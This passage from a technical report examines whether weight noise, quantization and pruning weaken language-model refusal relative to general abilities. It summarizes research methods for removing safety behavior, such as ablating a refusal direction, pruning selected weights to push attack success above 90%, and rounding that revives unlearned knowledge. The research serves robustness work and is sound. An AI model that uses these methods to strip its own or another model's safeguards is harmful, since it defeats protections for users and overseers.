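The margin model also shows how arithmetic can fail before refusal even if each arithmetic step is more reliable than the refusal decision. Suppose a solution takes thirty steps and noise has an independent 1% chance of ruining each one. The whole solution succeeds with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%, while a single refusal decision with a 5% chance of flipping holds 95% of the time.

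Each step of the solution has a margin of 2.3σ, and the refusal has a margin of 1.6σ. If the noise doubles, the solution succeeds only 2% of the time, while the refusal still holds 79% of the time. For the refusal to be as fragile as the solution was before the noise doubled, it would need a 26% chance of flipping, which corresponds to a margin of 0.64σ. Refusal would therefore fail first only if its margin were less than about 28% of a typical step's.

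Counting thirty fragile steps may overstate the risk to mathematics, because many changed tokens only alter the wording and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. Refusal is also not always a single decision. In Kaya's human-labeled data, many of the replies marked harmful began like a refusal and then started to help.

A harmful answer may need many correct steps. If noise breaks 5% of refusals and the model then completes a thirty-step answer 74% of the time, about 3.7% of requests yield a usable answer. If the noise doubles, it breaks 21% of refusals, but the model completes so few answers that only about 0.4% of requests yield a usable one. Refusal has become worse while ASR has fallen, which is another reason to measure coherence. Noise would not offer this protection against harmful requests that need only a sentence or two in reply.

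### Tests of the margin model

The most thorough test used reward models, which score answers so that developers can select or train on the better ones. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, rounded such models to 4 bits and checked which of two answers scored higher. They measured σ from the changes in the scores instead of fitting it to the flips. In their main set of models, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula still predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, typically by 20% to 45%.

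It erred in the opposite direction for some generative judges, which are language models that reply "A" or "B" when asked which answer is better, predicting too few flips in two of six settings. The largest error was for Qwen2.5-3B, where it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%. These judges flipped some decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, which Gaussian noise almost never does. This matters because refusal also depends on next-token scores, so a chat model probably resembles the judges more than the reward models.

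The margin was better at identifying which decisions would flip than at predicting how many. When the new data resembled the old, Shewale and colleagues got more accurate totals by measuring churn on 200 problems and assuming the same rate for the rest. On a different kind of data, the margin formula had an average error of about 1 point or less, compared with 3.4 points for the measured rate. A safety tester should therefore measure flips directly where possible and use margins to find the prompts most at risk.

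The Gaussian curve did better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026). With one fitted scale, it differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 points on LLaDA, the model that fills in masked text, and 0.8 points on a similar model. Near-ties flipped about half the time, as the formula predicts. This was an easier test because the scale was fitted to the same flips used to test the curve.

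The evidence on refusal itself is thinner. In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding, using the margin at the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, but it correctly predicted that the refusals with the smallest margins in the original model would be the ones to break. Because the shortfall concerned rounding error, it does not show that the noise model would also underestimate flips under the random errors of analog hardware.

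Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, proposed instead that rounding mainly shrinks margins, turning a margin m into about c·m + b, with c usually below 1. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this fit predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision, because a smaller positive margin is still positive, but it makes the decision easier for noise to flip. With c at 0.8, a margin of 3σ becomes 2.4σ, and the chance that noise of scale σ flips the decision rises from 0.13% to 0.8%.

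Later tests support this only in part. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink, but allowing for it improved their predictions in only 17 of 30 cases. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested compressed versions of a small decision model. The finding that held for every kind of compression was simply that flips occur mostly where the original margin was small. Felicio found that compression pushed the margins of close decisions down about as often as up. This is compatible with shrinkage, since losing 20% of a very small margin changes almost nothing. Shrinkage would matter mainly for firm refusals, which random noise alone would rarely break.

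The offset b could matter more for safety, because it moves every margin in the same direction. Averaged over many chips, random hardware errors should not shift the margins in any particular direction. But on any one chip, programming noise is fixed and could weaken the refusal of many similar prompts together. The formula predicts the average loss over many chips, but not how much worse the worst chip would be.

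## Is safety training stored in a small part of the weights?

Weight errors break a refusal only by disturbing the weights that produce it, so it matters how many weights those are and what else they do. Premise 1 of the argument is that safety training changes the weights only a little or in only a few places, and premise 4 is that general abilities depend on more of the weights. Researchers who call safety training shallow may mean that the safety weight change S is small in norm, that it is low in rank, that it involves few weights, or that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

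A matrix has rank one if its output is always a single fixed direction scaled by one weighted combination of its inputs. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A change to a matrix can be small by one measure and large by another. In a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, adding 0.001 to every weight is a change of norm 1 and rank one, but it alters all million weights. Adding 0.032 to each of the thousand weights on the diagonal has about the same norm and alters only 0.1% of the weights, but it has rank 1,000, the highest possible.

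The claim that safety training makes only a small change in norm mostly holds, since all the training after pretraining changed the weights of the eight models compared earlier by only 0.6% to 16%. The claim that it changes few weights looks wrong if taken literally, because Wang found changes in every weight tensor of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal could still depend on a small part of these changes.

### The refusal direction

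The best-known evidence of concentration comes from a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in each model studied that strongly influences refusal. A direction r is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector x, and the sum r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … measures the component of x along r. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), Arditi and colleagues could suppress refusal by removing this component and make the model refuse harmless requests by adding it.

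In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) removed this component from seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. Scores fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.5 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test. This is good evidence that a model can lose refusal and keep its other abilities. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that several directions control it together.

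A single direction in the activations does not imply that only a few weights matter. Each number in x is a sum over thousands of weights, and many layers add their outputs to x in turn, so almost every weight in those layers can move x along r.

It does not imply that S has low rank, either, although a low-rank change can be enough to produce refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare et al. (2026) removed whole layers from four small chat models, then retrained them with adapters, which add a rank-16 change to each matrix without altering the original weights. A sixth of the training text was replies to harmful requests and to a similar number of harmless ones. The models' safety score, which averages the share of unsafe requests they refuse and the share of harmless ones they answer, returned to 96–104% of its original value. But these models had already had safety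 training, so a base model might need a larger change. The experiment also doesn't show the rank of the change that developers make in practice.

### The first few tokens of a reply

A chat model's opening words usually show whether it will help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training relies too heavily on this opening. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) also note in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that openings such as "Sure" and "I am sorry" have a large effect on what follows. For some of their experiments, they kept only the opening of each refusal.

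*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports supporting measurements from a model from which weights were removed to make it safer. The model's predictions on the text of unsafe prompts hardly changed, so it apparently understood them as well as before. But it assigned lower probabilities to the first tokens of unsafe replies and higher ones to standard refusal phrases. On one set of harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

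All of this concerns when the model decides to refuse, not where that decision is stored. A model uses the same weights to compute the first token of a reply as the hundredth, so an early decision can depend on as many weights as a late one. On an analog chip, an early decision makes the margins at the first few tokens especially important. But those margins don't fully determine whether the model refuses, since the replies in Kaya's examples began like refusals and then helped.

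### Installing only part of the safety change

Zong and colleagues looked for where refusal is stored in the weights themselves. They used two pairs of models, each with one model that had safety training and one of the same design that did not. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, which in this report's notation adds S to W₀ only at the copied weights. In the second pair, S also includes changes from training to follow instructions.

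Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. In their largest test, Zong and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They chose only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the untrained one answered, so copying everything would by definition give 100 in both columns.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
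|---|---|---|
| Attention parts of all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward parts of all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both parts, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both parts, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The feed-forward parts restored more refusals than the attention parts, but they also hold about seven times as many weights in this model, which has 28 layers and is based on Qwen. Per weight, the two restored about the same number of refusals. Layers 8–11 contain a seventh of the feed-forward weights and restored 13 refusals, about a fifth of the 61 restored by all the feed-forward weights together. This concentration is mild, but it seems to recur. In a search for the most useful groups of four layers, layers 8–11 came first for both pairs on all three sets of harmful requests.

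The effects of the layer groups also aren't additive. Layers 16–19 restored at most 7 refusals alone and layers 8–11 restored 13, but together they restored 29. Adding the last of the seven groups, layers 0–3, reduced the number from 64 to 61. In the second pair, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, no group of four layers restored more than 2 of 30 refusals, but all eight groups together restored 21 on one of the test sets.

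This makes it hard to say how much any one part contributes to refusal. When Zong and colleagues added the trained attention weights to the untrained model, they restored only 8 refusals, but a model with every trained feed-forward weight and untrained attention refused 39 fewer requests than the fully trained one. A small number of weights that belong to neither part may account for some of the gap. Damaging a part can therefore remove many more refusals than that part can produce on its own.

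Kazemi and colleagues found that a few neurons can determine whether a model refuses, as did Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A neuron here is a single value computed inside the feed-forward parts of the model, though each one takes its input from thousands of weights. In four Qwen models, Kazemi and colleagues found that these neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts before any safety training. If this is typical, safety training mainly connects an existing signal to the act of refusing, which would help explain why a small change is enough.

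### Separating safety weights from general ones

Pruning approaches the question from the other end, by removing weights from a finished model to see which ones refusal cannot do without. Wei and colleagues carried out the standard study of this kind on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They prepared one set of harmful requests with refusals and another of ordinary instructions with answers. For every weight w and each set, they calculated

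score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss, which is high when the model considers the example replies improbable, and ∂L/∂w is how quickly the loss changes with the weight. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

A weight may score high on refusals because it serves refusal in particular, or because it serves grammar and comprehension, which a refusal also needs. Wei and colleagues therefore selected the weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the ordinary answers. Similarly, for ranks, they found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and kept only the part outside the directions that mattered most for ordinary answers.

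In Llama-2-7B, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the ASR from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was also enough to raise the ASR. One such removal raised it to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. Results for the larger model were similar.

Wei and colleagues had to exclude the shared weights because the weights that matter most for refusal are evidently ones the model also needs for other tasks. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the single most important rank for refusal lowered it to 38%. Both results are close to the 37.5% or so that guessing would give on these six tests.

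The results for individual weights are slightly weaker than they first appear. An accuracy of 50% would mean the model had lost about two fifths of its score above guessing. None of the six tests requires a long answer or a calculation. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success in the attack success rate (ASR), even if the reply was useless. The rank result is stronger because accuracy did not fall.

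The figure of 3% also depends on the method. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar loss of refusal by removing about 2,600 times fewer weights. Their main experiment instead looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers. In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even from models that could no longer refuse. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from the same matrices did not have this effect. General abilities declined slightly. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the models now refused too much.

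Orgad and colleagues found that refusing a request and writing a harmful answer are largely separate abilities, since they could impair either and leave the other intact. They traced refusal to a short run of neighboring layers, while harmful answers depended on layers throughout the model. They could not remove harmful answers nearly as cleanly from models without safety training. Safety training therefore seems to change how the model organizes its ability to write harmful answers, as well as adding refusals.

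### What ordinary pruning does to refusal

People who prune a model to save memory remove whatever seems least useful in general, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. Dhoka and colleagues pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights by removing the layers that changed their input the least. Before any retraining, the pruned models refused 29–51% of unsafe requests, down from 66–97%.

Other abilities declined more, which weakens the support this result gives to the argument for concern. The table gives the percentage of each original score that remained, after correcting the knowledge and safety scores for guessing.

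| Model | Layers removed | Mathematics | Following instructions | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 7% | 43% | −5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 6% | 33% | 68% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 2% | 66% | 9% | 64% |

Mathematics and the ability to call software functions in the right format collapsed in every model. Safety held up better than knowledge in three of the four, although Llama and OLMo had scored so close to guessing on the knowledge test that their figures mean little. Removing fewer layers gave the same order. With one layer removed, Llama kept 35% of its mathematics score and at least 75% of each of its other scores, including safety.

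Some of the lost refusals may also reflect general damage to the model. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. This method agreed with a human rater on 92% of a sample of replies, but the researchers did not check whether the replies to unsafe requests that weren't counted as refusals were harmful. The pruned Llama produced readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, so it was probably not much use to anyone seeking detailed instructions.

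Refusal was also easier to restore. The retraining that returned the safety scores to roughly their original level brought mathematics back to only 15% to 38%. The training examples mattered, however. After one retraining run that included no replies to harmful requests, Qwen refused 50% of unsafe requests, down from 97% before pruning, and 6% of harmless ones, down from 51%.

Other studies of ordinary pruning also report losses, though few isolate refusal. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that pruning generally lowered scores on several measures of trustworthiness in models with around 7 billion weights. The losses were larger when the method had to remove two of every four neighboring weights than when it had to remove four of every eight. Both rules remove half of the weights, but the first leaves less choice about which ones to keep. In Wei and colleagues' experiments,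 removing 10% of the weights at random noticeably weakened safety and also pushed general accuracy below 50%.

Pruning can also raise refusal, but in the studies that found this, the researchers used safety data to choose which weights to remove. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* is the clearest case. Wei and colleagues found a smaller effect when they removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores. The model became slightly harder to manipulate, and its accuracy stayed largely stable.

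### Removing weights and blurring them

The decision margin makes clear two ways in which removing selected weights differs from the slight blurring of all weights on an analog chip. Let g₁ be the sensitivity of the refusal margin m to the first weight, meaning how much m rises per unit of increase in w₁, and so on for the others. For small changes, removing a selected group of weights changes the margin by about

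−(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

with one term for each removed weight. Hardware errors e₁, e₂ and so on change it by about

e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …

with one term for every weight in the model.

The first difference is that the effects of pruning add up. Someone who prunes refusal weights picks those whose removal lowers the margin. Random errors raise the margin about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. Suppose that 10,000 weights each contribute 0.001 to the margin. Removing them all lowers it by 10. If each weight instead has a random error of 22% of its size, each contribution moves up or down by about 0.00022, and the total changes by only about 0.00022 × √10,000 = 0.022. Errors in the model's other weights add to this, but they are also about as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

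For this reason, the relative error size is a poor guide to the effects of pruning. Pruning 3% of the weights gives a relative error size of about 17% if the removed weights are of typical size, and pruning 0.001% gives about 0.3%. The programming noise of the IBM chip described earlier is larger than either, at about 22%, but it may still damage refusal less than the pruning did, because Wei and colleagues chose which weights to remove and the noise is not targeted.

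The second difference is that noise changes very small weights more than pruning does, and large weights much less. In the earlier example of a channel whose largest weight is 0.2, noise changes each weight by about 0.004, which is twice the effect of removing a weight of 0.002 but a fiftieth of the effect of removing the largest. Pruning scores multiply a weight's sensitivity by its size, so small weights are treated as dispensable even where the model is sensitive to them.

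In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the loss on safety examples rose when they added noise to one layer of a model at a time, and when they rounded one layer at a time. The layers where these errors did the most harm were often not those with the highest pruning scores. They then gave the model a little extra training in selected layers to make its refusals more robust. Selecting layers by their sensitivity to noise and rounding usually gave the best results, and gave at least comparable results in every test. Selecting them by pruning scores also worked well against weight noise. An engineer who wants to protect refusal on an analog chip should still measure sensitivity to the errors that the chip makes, because the weights that a pruning study links to refusal may not be the ones where those errors do the most harm.

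### Do refusal and general ability share weights?

If refusal had its own weights, searches using different sets of harmful requests should find the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running four published methods for finding such weights on ten sets of examples each. For every method and model, they divided the number of weights, or groups of weights, that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one. Identical results would give 1. Most values lay between 0.28 and 0.72. When they excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the values fell, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18. They could not reproduce the results of the fourth method, which locates safety in consecutive middle layers.

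This measure is strict because it counts only weights that appear in all ten results. If each result contained a random 90% of one common set of weights, the value would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The findings are therefore compatible with a common core of weights whose exact membership depends on the examples. But they are evidence against a fixed set of weights used only for refusal, especially since the overlap shrinks once the shared weights are removed.

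Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a similar conclusion by examining how safety training changes the weights. For five Llama and Qwen models, they calculated the difference between the base model's weights and the safety-trained model's, and extracted its main directions, the rank-one pieces that account for most of its norm. They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This part increased mathematical skill or harmful behavior, depending on the training, more than the part along random directions did. The model thus appears to be sensitive to changes of any kind along the main directions of safety training. The test measured the effect of later training along these directions, not whether the model's existing refusals depend on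 them.

Safety and general ability can share weights and still be partly separate. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and general weights in the feed-forward parts than in the attention parts, and work on the refusal direction shows that a model can lose refusal and almost nothing else. Refusal relies on general comprehension to recognize a harmful request and on a smaller, separate mechanism to act on that recognition. A targeted change can disable that mechanism and leave comprehension intact, but random errors are not concentrated in either one.

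### Are general abilities more widely spread?

For factual knowledge, premise 4 has some direct support. Orgad and colleagues took the method that had isolated the weights behind harmful answers and used it on the weights behind correct answers in a trivia quiz. Removing this knowledge also reduced the model's other abilities, including its ability to write harmful answers, roughly in proportion. Knowledge thus seems more entangled with the rest of the model than refusal is.

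General abilities can also depend on very few weights. Orgad and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found single "super weights" whose removal ruins a model's general performance. If relying on a few critical weights makes refusal fragile, it must make fluent writing fragile too. Both are reasons for an engineer to worry, but neither shows that a small random error in the critical weights would have the same effect as deleting them.

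Even where safety training is stored in a small part of the weights, general abilities do not necessarily last longer because they are more widely spread. Using many weights protects an ability only if some can make up for errors in others. If the ability needs all of them to be right, each additional weight is another place where an error can do harm. Multi-step mathematics seems closer to this second case. *UniComp* (2026) reports results for two models after half their weights were removed by a common method that spares those with the largest effect on a layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B had a summary score of 84 for knowledge but only 40 for reasoning, and it solved 19% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better and solved 76%, but reasoning was its lowest score too.

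## Can noise larger than the safety change erase it?

Premise 3 is that an error E larger than the safety weight change S erases S. The running weights, W₀ + S + E, still include S, so the premise depends on whether S still has its effect on the model's outputs. A short calculation can check this for a single matrix.

### One matrix and one input

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of about 0.02 × 4,096 = 82. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 has a norm of 6.1, so the relative error size is 7.5%. If S has a norm of 1, it is 1.2% of the norm of the weights, close to the changes in the two larger Qwen models compared earlier. The noise is then six times as large as S, so by premise 3 it should erase S.

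Suppose that S has rank one. It then measures how far the input x points along one direction v, and moves the output by that amount along another direction u:

Sx = u · (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …)

Here u, v and x all have length 1, and the sum in brackets is the overlap between the input and v. If a harmful request has an overlap of 0.5, S moves the output by 0.5 along u. The noise moves the output along u by a random amount of about 0.0015, so the effect of S in this direction is more than 300 times as large.

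The norm of the noise is misleading because the noise spreads over 4,096 output directions. Across all of them, it moves the output by 0.0015 × √4,096, or about 0.1, which is a fifth as far as S does. Even for the input of length 1 that it distorts most, the noise moves the output by only about 0.19.

A random input has a typical overlap of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. S then moves the output by 0.016 and the noise moves it by about 0.1, so the noise is again six times as large. Comparing norms therefore gives the right ratio for the total change in the output when the input is unrelated to S. Along u alone, S is still about ten times as strong as the noise. If refusal in later layers depends mainly on one direction, as the work on the refusal direction suggests, the comparison along u is the relevant one.

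### A safety change as diffuse as the noise

Premise 3 is more plausible if S looks like noise. If every weight changes by an independent random amount of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024, S again has a norm of 1, but its effect along any output direction chosen in advance is now a sixth of the noise's.

| Safety change of norm 1 | Effect of S along the chosen direction | Effect of noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
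| Rank one, input with overlap 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 333 |
| Rank one, random input | 0.016 | 0.0015 | 10 |
| Spread at random over all weights | 0.00024 | 0.0015 | 0.16 |

Training does not change weights at random, however. Let g be the list of sensitivities of the refusal margin to each weight, as in the comparison of pruning and noise. For small changes,

effect of S ÷ effect of noise = |S| · cos θ / σ

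where |S| is the norm of S, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and cos θ is the cosine similarity between S and g. In the example, S has the larger effect on refusal if cos θ is above 0.0015. Two unrelated lists of 16.8 million numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.00024, so S only has to match g about six times better than chance.

The same rule holds for other noise sizes. If the noise has 37 times the norm of S, the highest ratio in the earlier comparison of chat models, S has to match g 37 times better than chance. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is a cosine similarity of only 0.0004. Safety training adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely, so a worse match would be surprising on the kinds of request used in training. The match could be much weaker on unfamiliar requests.

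Measured weight changes fall between the two extremes in the table. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the strongest direction of each matrix accounted for 4.2% of the squared norm of the change when a small Qwen model learned to follow instructions and 5.8% when it learned from preferences, compared with 0.6% for random noise. If the strongest direction in the example also accounted for 4.2%, it would have a norm of about 0.2. An input with an overlap of 0.5 would then move the output by 0.1 along that direction, still nearly 70 times the noise. The strongest direction may have nothing to do with refusal, since training on Wikipedia articles gave a similar concentration and training on text with scrambled word order gave a higher one.

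### Rounding a small change

Rounding seems more dangerous than noise because it can return a weight to exactly its old value. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that fine-tuning raises from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number erases the change by returning the weight to 5.

The example depends on the weight having started at exactly 5.0. If it had started anywhere from 5.2 up to 5.5, adding 0.3 would have carried it to or past 5.5, and it would have rounded to 6. Among weights spread evenly between whole numbers, 30% cross a boundary in this way. Each of them moves by a full 1, so the average change after rounding is 0.3, the same as before. In general, if a change δ is smaller than the rounding step q,

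share of weights that move = δ/q

average change after rounding = (δ/q) · q = δ

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) uses this result and adds the variance for a single weight, qδ − δ². It requires that a weight's position between two rounding levels is independent of how training changed the weight.

In the example matrix, 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 has a step of about 0.007. A rank-one S spread evenly over the matrix changes each weight by 0.00024, or 3.5% of a step. After rounding, 96.5% of the weights have the same value they would have had without safety training, and the other 3.5%, almost 600,000 weights, differ by a full step. For the input with an overlap of 0.5, these differences together move the output along u by 0.5, give or take 0.0013. A change far smaller than the rounding step survives almost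 perfectly because so many weights contribute to it.

Common measures of the weights can make this look like a failure. After rounding, the difference between the matrices with and without S has a norm of 5.4 instead of 1, and its cosine similarity with S is only 0.19.

### Unlearned knowledge that came back

The best-known evidence against this calculation comes from machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Models trained with these four retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision,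 and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

The table gives the scores for one of the four methods on the news articles. Recall measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original wording.

| Model | Recall of articles to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Before unlearning, 4-bit | 34.2 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 0.3 | 38.6 |
| After unlearning, 8-bit | 0.1 | 37.0 |
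| After unlearning, 4-bit | 33.2 | 48.2 |

At 4 bits, the model that had unlearned the articles scored almost the same as the model that had not unlearned them. Rounding also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. General damage would be unlikely to raise both scores, so the rounding seems to have undone the unlearning specifically. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more refined rounding methods, gave similar results. Two unlearning methods without the constraint scored zero on everything at full precision, so little can be learned from their forgetting.

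Like safety training, unlearning is a small change made late in training that suppresses something the model can already do. If refusal behaved as unlearning does, premise 3 would be correct for 4-bit rounding.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the small size of the change. Unlearning uses small training steps to protect other abilities, so most weights still round to the same value as before. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of edited weights that cross a 4-bit rounding boundary. But the calculation above shows that a change can survive when only 3.5% of weights cross a boundary, so the small size of the change is not enough to explain the failure.

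### Why unlearning failed

Yuan and Yuan traced much of the failure to the training software. It stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, and rounded them to the nearest bf16 value after every training step. The gaps between neighboring bf16 values are wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00006 to round to a new value, but a weight of 0.002 only has to change by 0.000008. The training steps were at most about 0.00001, so rounding removed every change to the larger weights, and more steps didn't help.

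In the test on news articles, 83% of the weights were frozen. Of the weights that changed, 99% were within 0.004 of zero. Some kinds of 4-bit rounding take nearly all weights this small to zero or to a tiny value next to it, both before and after unlearning. The positions of the changed weights were therefore far from random, and the condition for survival was not met.

Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only how the software rounded the stored weights. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, choosing the nearer value more often, so small steps count on average. This let 92% of the weights move. After rounding to FP4, a 4-bit format with a wide gap around zero, recall of the articles was 0.09, compared with 30.2 for the original procedure. Stochastic rounding also made the total change larger, which could have contributed to the lower recall. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training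 early, at points where both versions had forgotten the articles about equally well, FP4 rounding raised recall by 2 points with stochastic rounding and by 25 points without it.

Another experiment tested the effect of which weights change separately from the effect of the storage format. Yuan and Yuan trained a model of about a billion weights in 32-bit precision, but let only 9% of the weights change. FP4 rounding raised the measure of remembered material by 26 points when these were the weights closest to zero, but did not raise it when they were the largest weights or chosen at random.

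They found the same problem in a small test of refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to give a standard refusal to harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, then tested it on 100 new harmful requests. NF4, the other 4-bit format in the table, has a narrower gap around zero than FP4.

| Storage during training | Weights changed | Refused before rounding | FP4 | NF4 | Smallest 20% of weights pruned |
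|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, nearest value | 8% | 99% | 48% | 97% | 12% |
| bf16, stochastic | 67% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 32-bit | 58% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Rounding can therefore erase refusal if training has changed only weights near zero. The safety training here was crude, since before rounding all three versions also refused more than 90% of XSTest's safe prompts. The test is therefore good evidence about whether a trained response survives, but weak evidence about well-trained chat models. However, it is not unusual for training to leave many weights unchanged. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, early fine-tuning runs that stored weights in bf16 left 77% to 98% of them unchanged. Developers can detect the problem by counting the weights that safety training changed.

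Frozen weights are only part of the explanation. When Yuan and Yuan used a cruder 4-bit rounding, with one scale for each channel or for every 512 weights, stochastic rounding reduced the recovery of forgotten text by only 30% to 50%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the recovery to directions in the weights along which forgetting is unusually sensitive to small errors. This explanation is compatible with frozen weights but would matter more for analog chips, because random errors could also do damage along such directions.

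### Weights that start on a rounding level

Small changes also disappear if the weights sit exactly on rounding levels before training, like the 5.0 in the example. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this by adding a fine-tuning change to Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights, and storing the result in the model's original format. In bf16, the change lost 66% of its norm. In a version of the model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, it lost 93%, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. But the change's norm was only about 0.009% of the norm of the weights, compared with 0.6% or more in the chat models discussed earlier.

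The same effect may explain the most direct evidence for concern. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to speak in a particular style, which raised its style score from 0.2 to 1.7 out of 2. Simple 8-bit rounding lowered the score to 1.1 while general ability held steady. They conclude that small fine-tuning changes are more vulnerable to rounding than broad abilities. But DeepSeek had released the original weights in an 8-bit format, so they were already on rounding levels before fine-tuning. When Yu and colleagues searched for the rounding scale that stayed closest to the fine-tuned weights, the style score dropped to as low as 0.26, probably because the search had come close to the original levels. A model whose original weights had never been rounded to 8 bits would have no such levels.

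On an analog chip, this matters if each weight can only take one of 16 levels, as in the IBM and Micron prototype. If a developer applied a small safety update to weights already rounded to those levels, then rounded them again in the same way, the update could vanish completely. Programming noise would not bring it back, because the target levels would be the same as before. A chip that can be programmed to any target conductance does not have this problem, because random noise does not round small changes away.

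### From one matrix to a whole model

A language model has hundreds of weight matrices. Llama-3 8B has 224, seven in each of its 32 layers. If S raised the refusal margin by the same amount in each matrix, and the effects added up, the total would be 224 times the effect in one matrix. Independent random errors would grow only by a factor of √224, or about 15. The ratio of S's effect to the error would therefore be about 15 times larger than in a single matrix.

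But the effects don't just add up, because the model contains nonlinear steps. S acts only when its input overlaps with the right direction, and earlier layers produce that input. If noise stops those layers from detecting that a request is harmful, the overlap could fall from 0.5 to almost nothing, and S would have almost no effect even if it were intact.

Nonlinear steps can also turn random errors into a consistent loss. Models such as Llama rescale their vectors to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward layer. If noise adds an error half as long as the vector and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks every component of the original vector by 11%, including the one that leads to refusal. This could contribute to the shrinking margins that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed.

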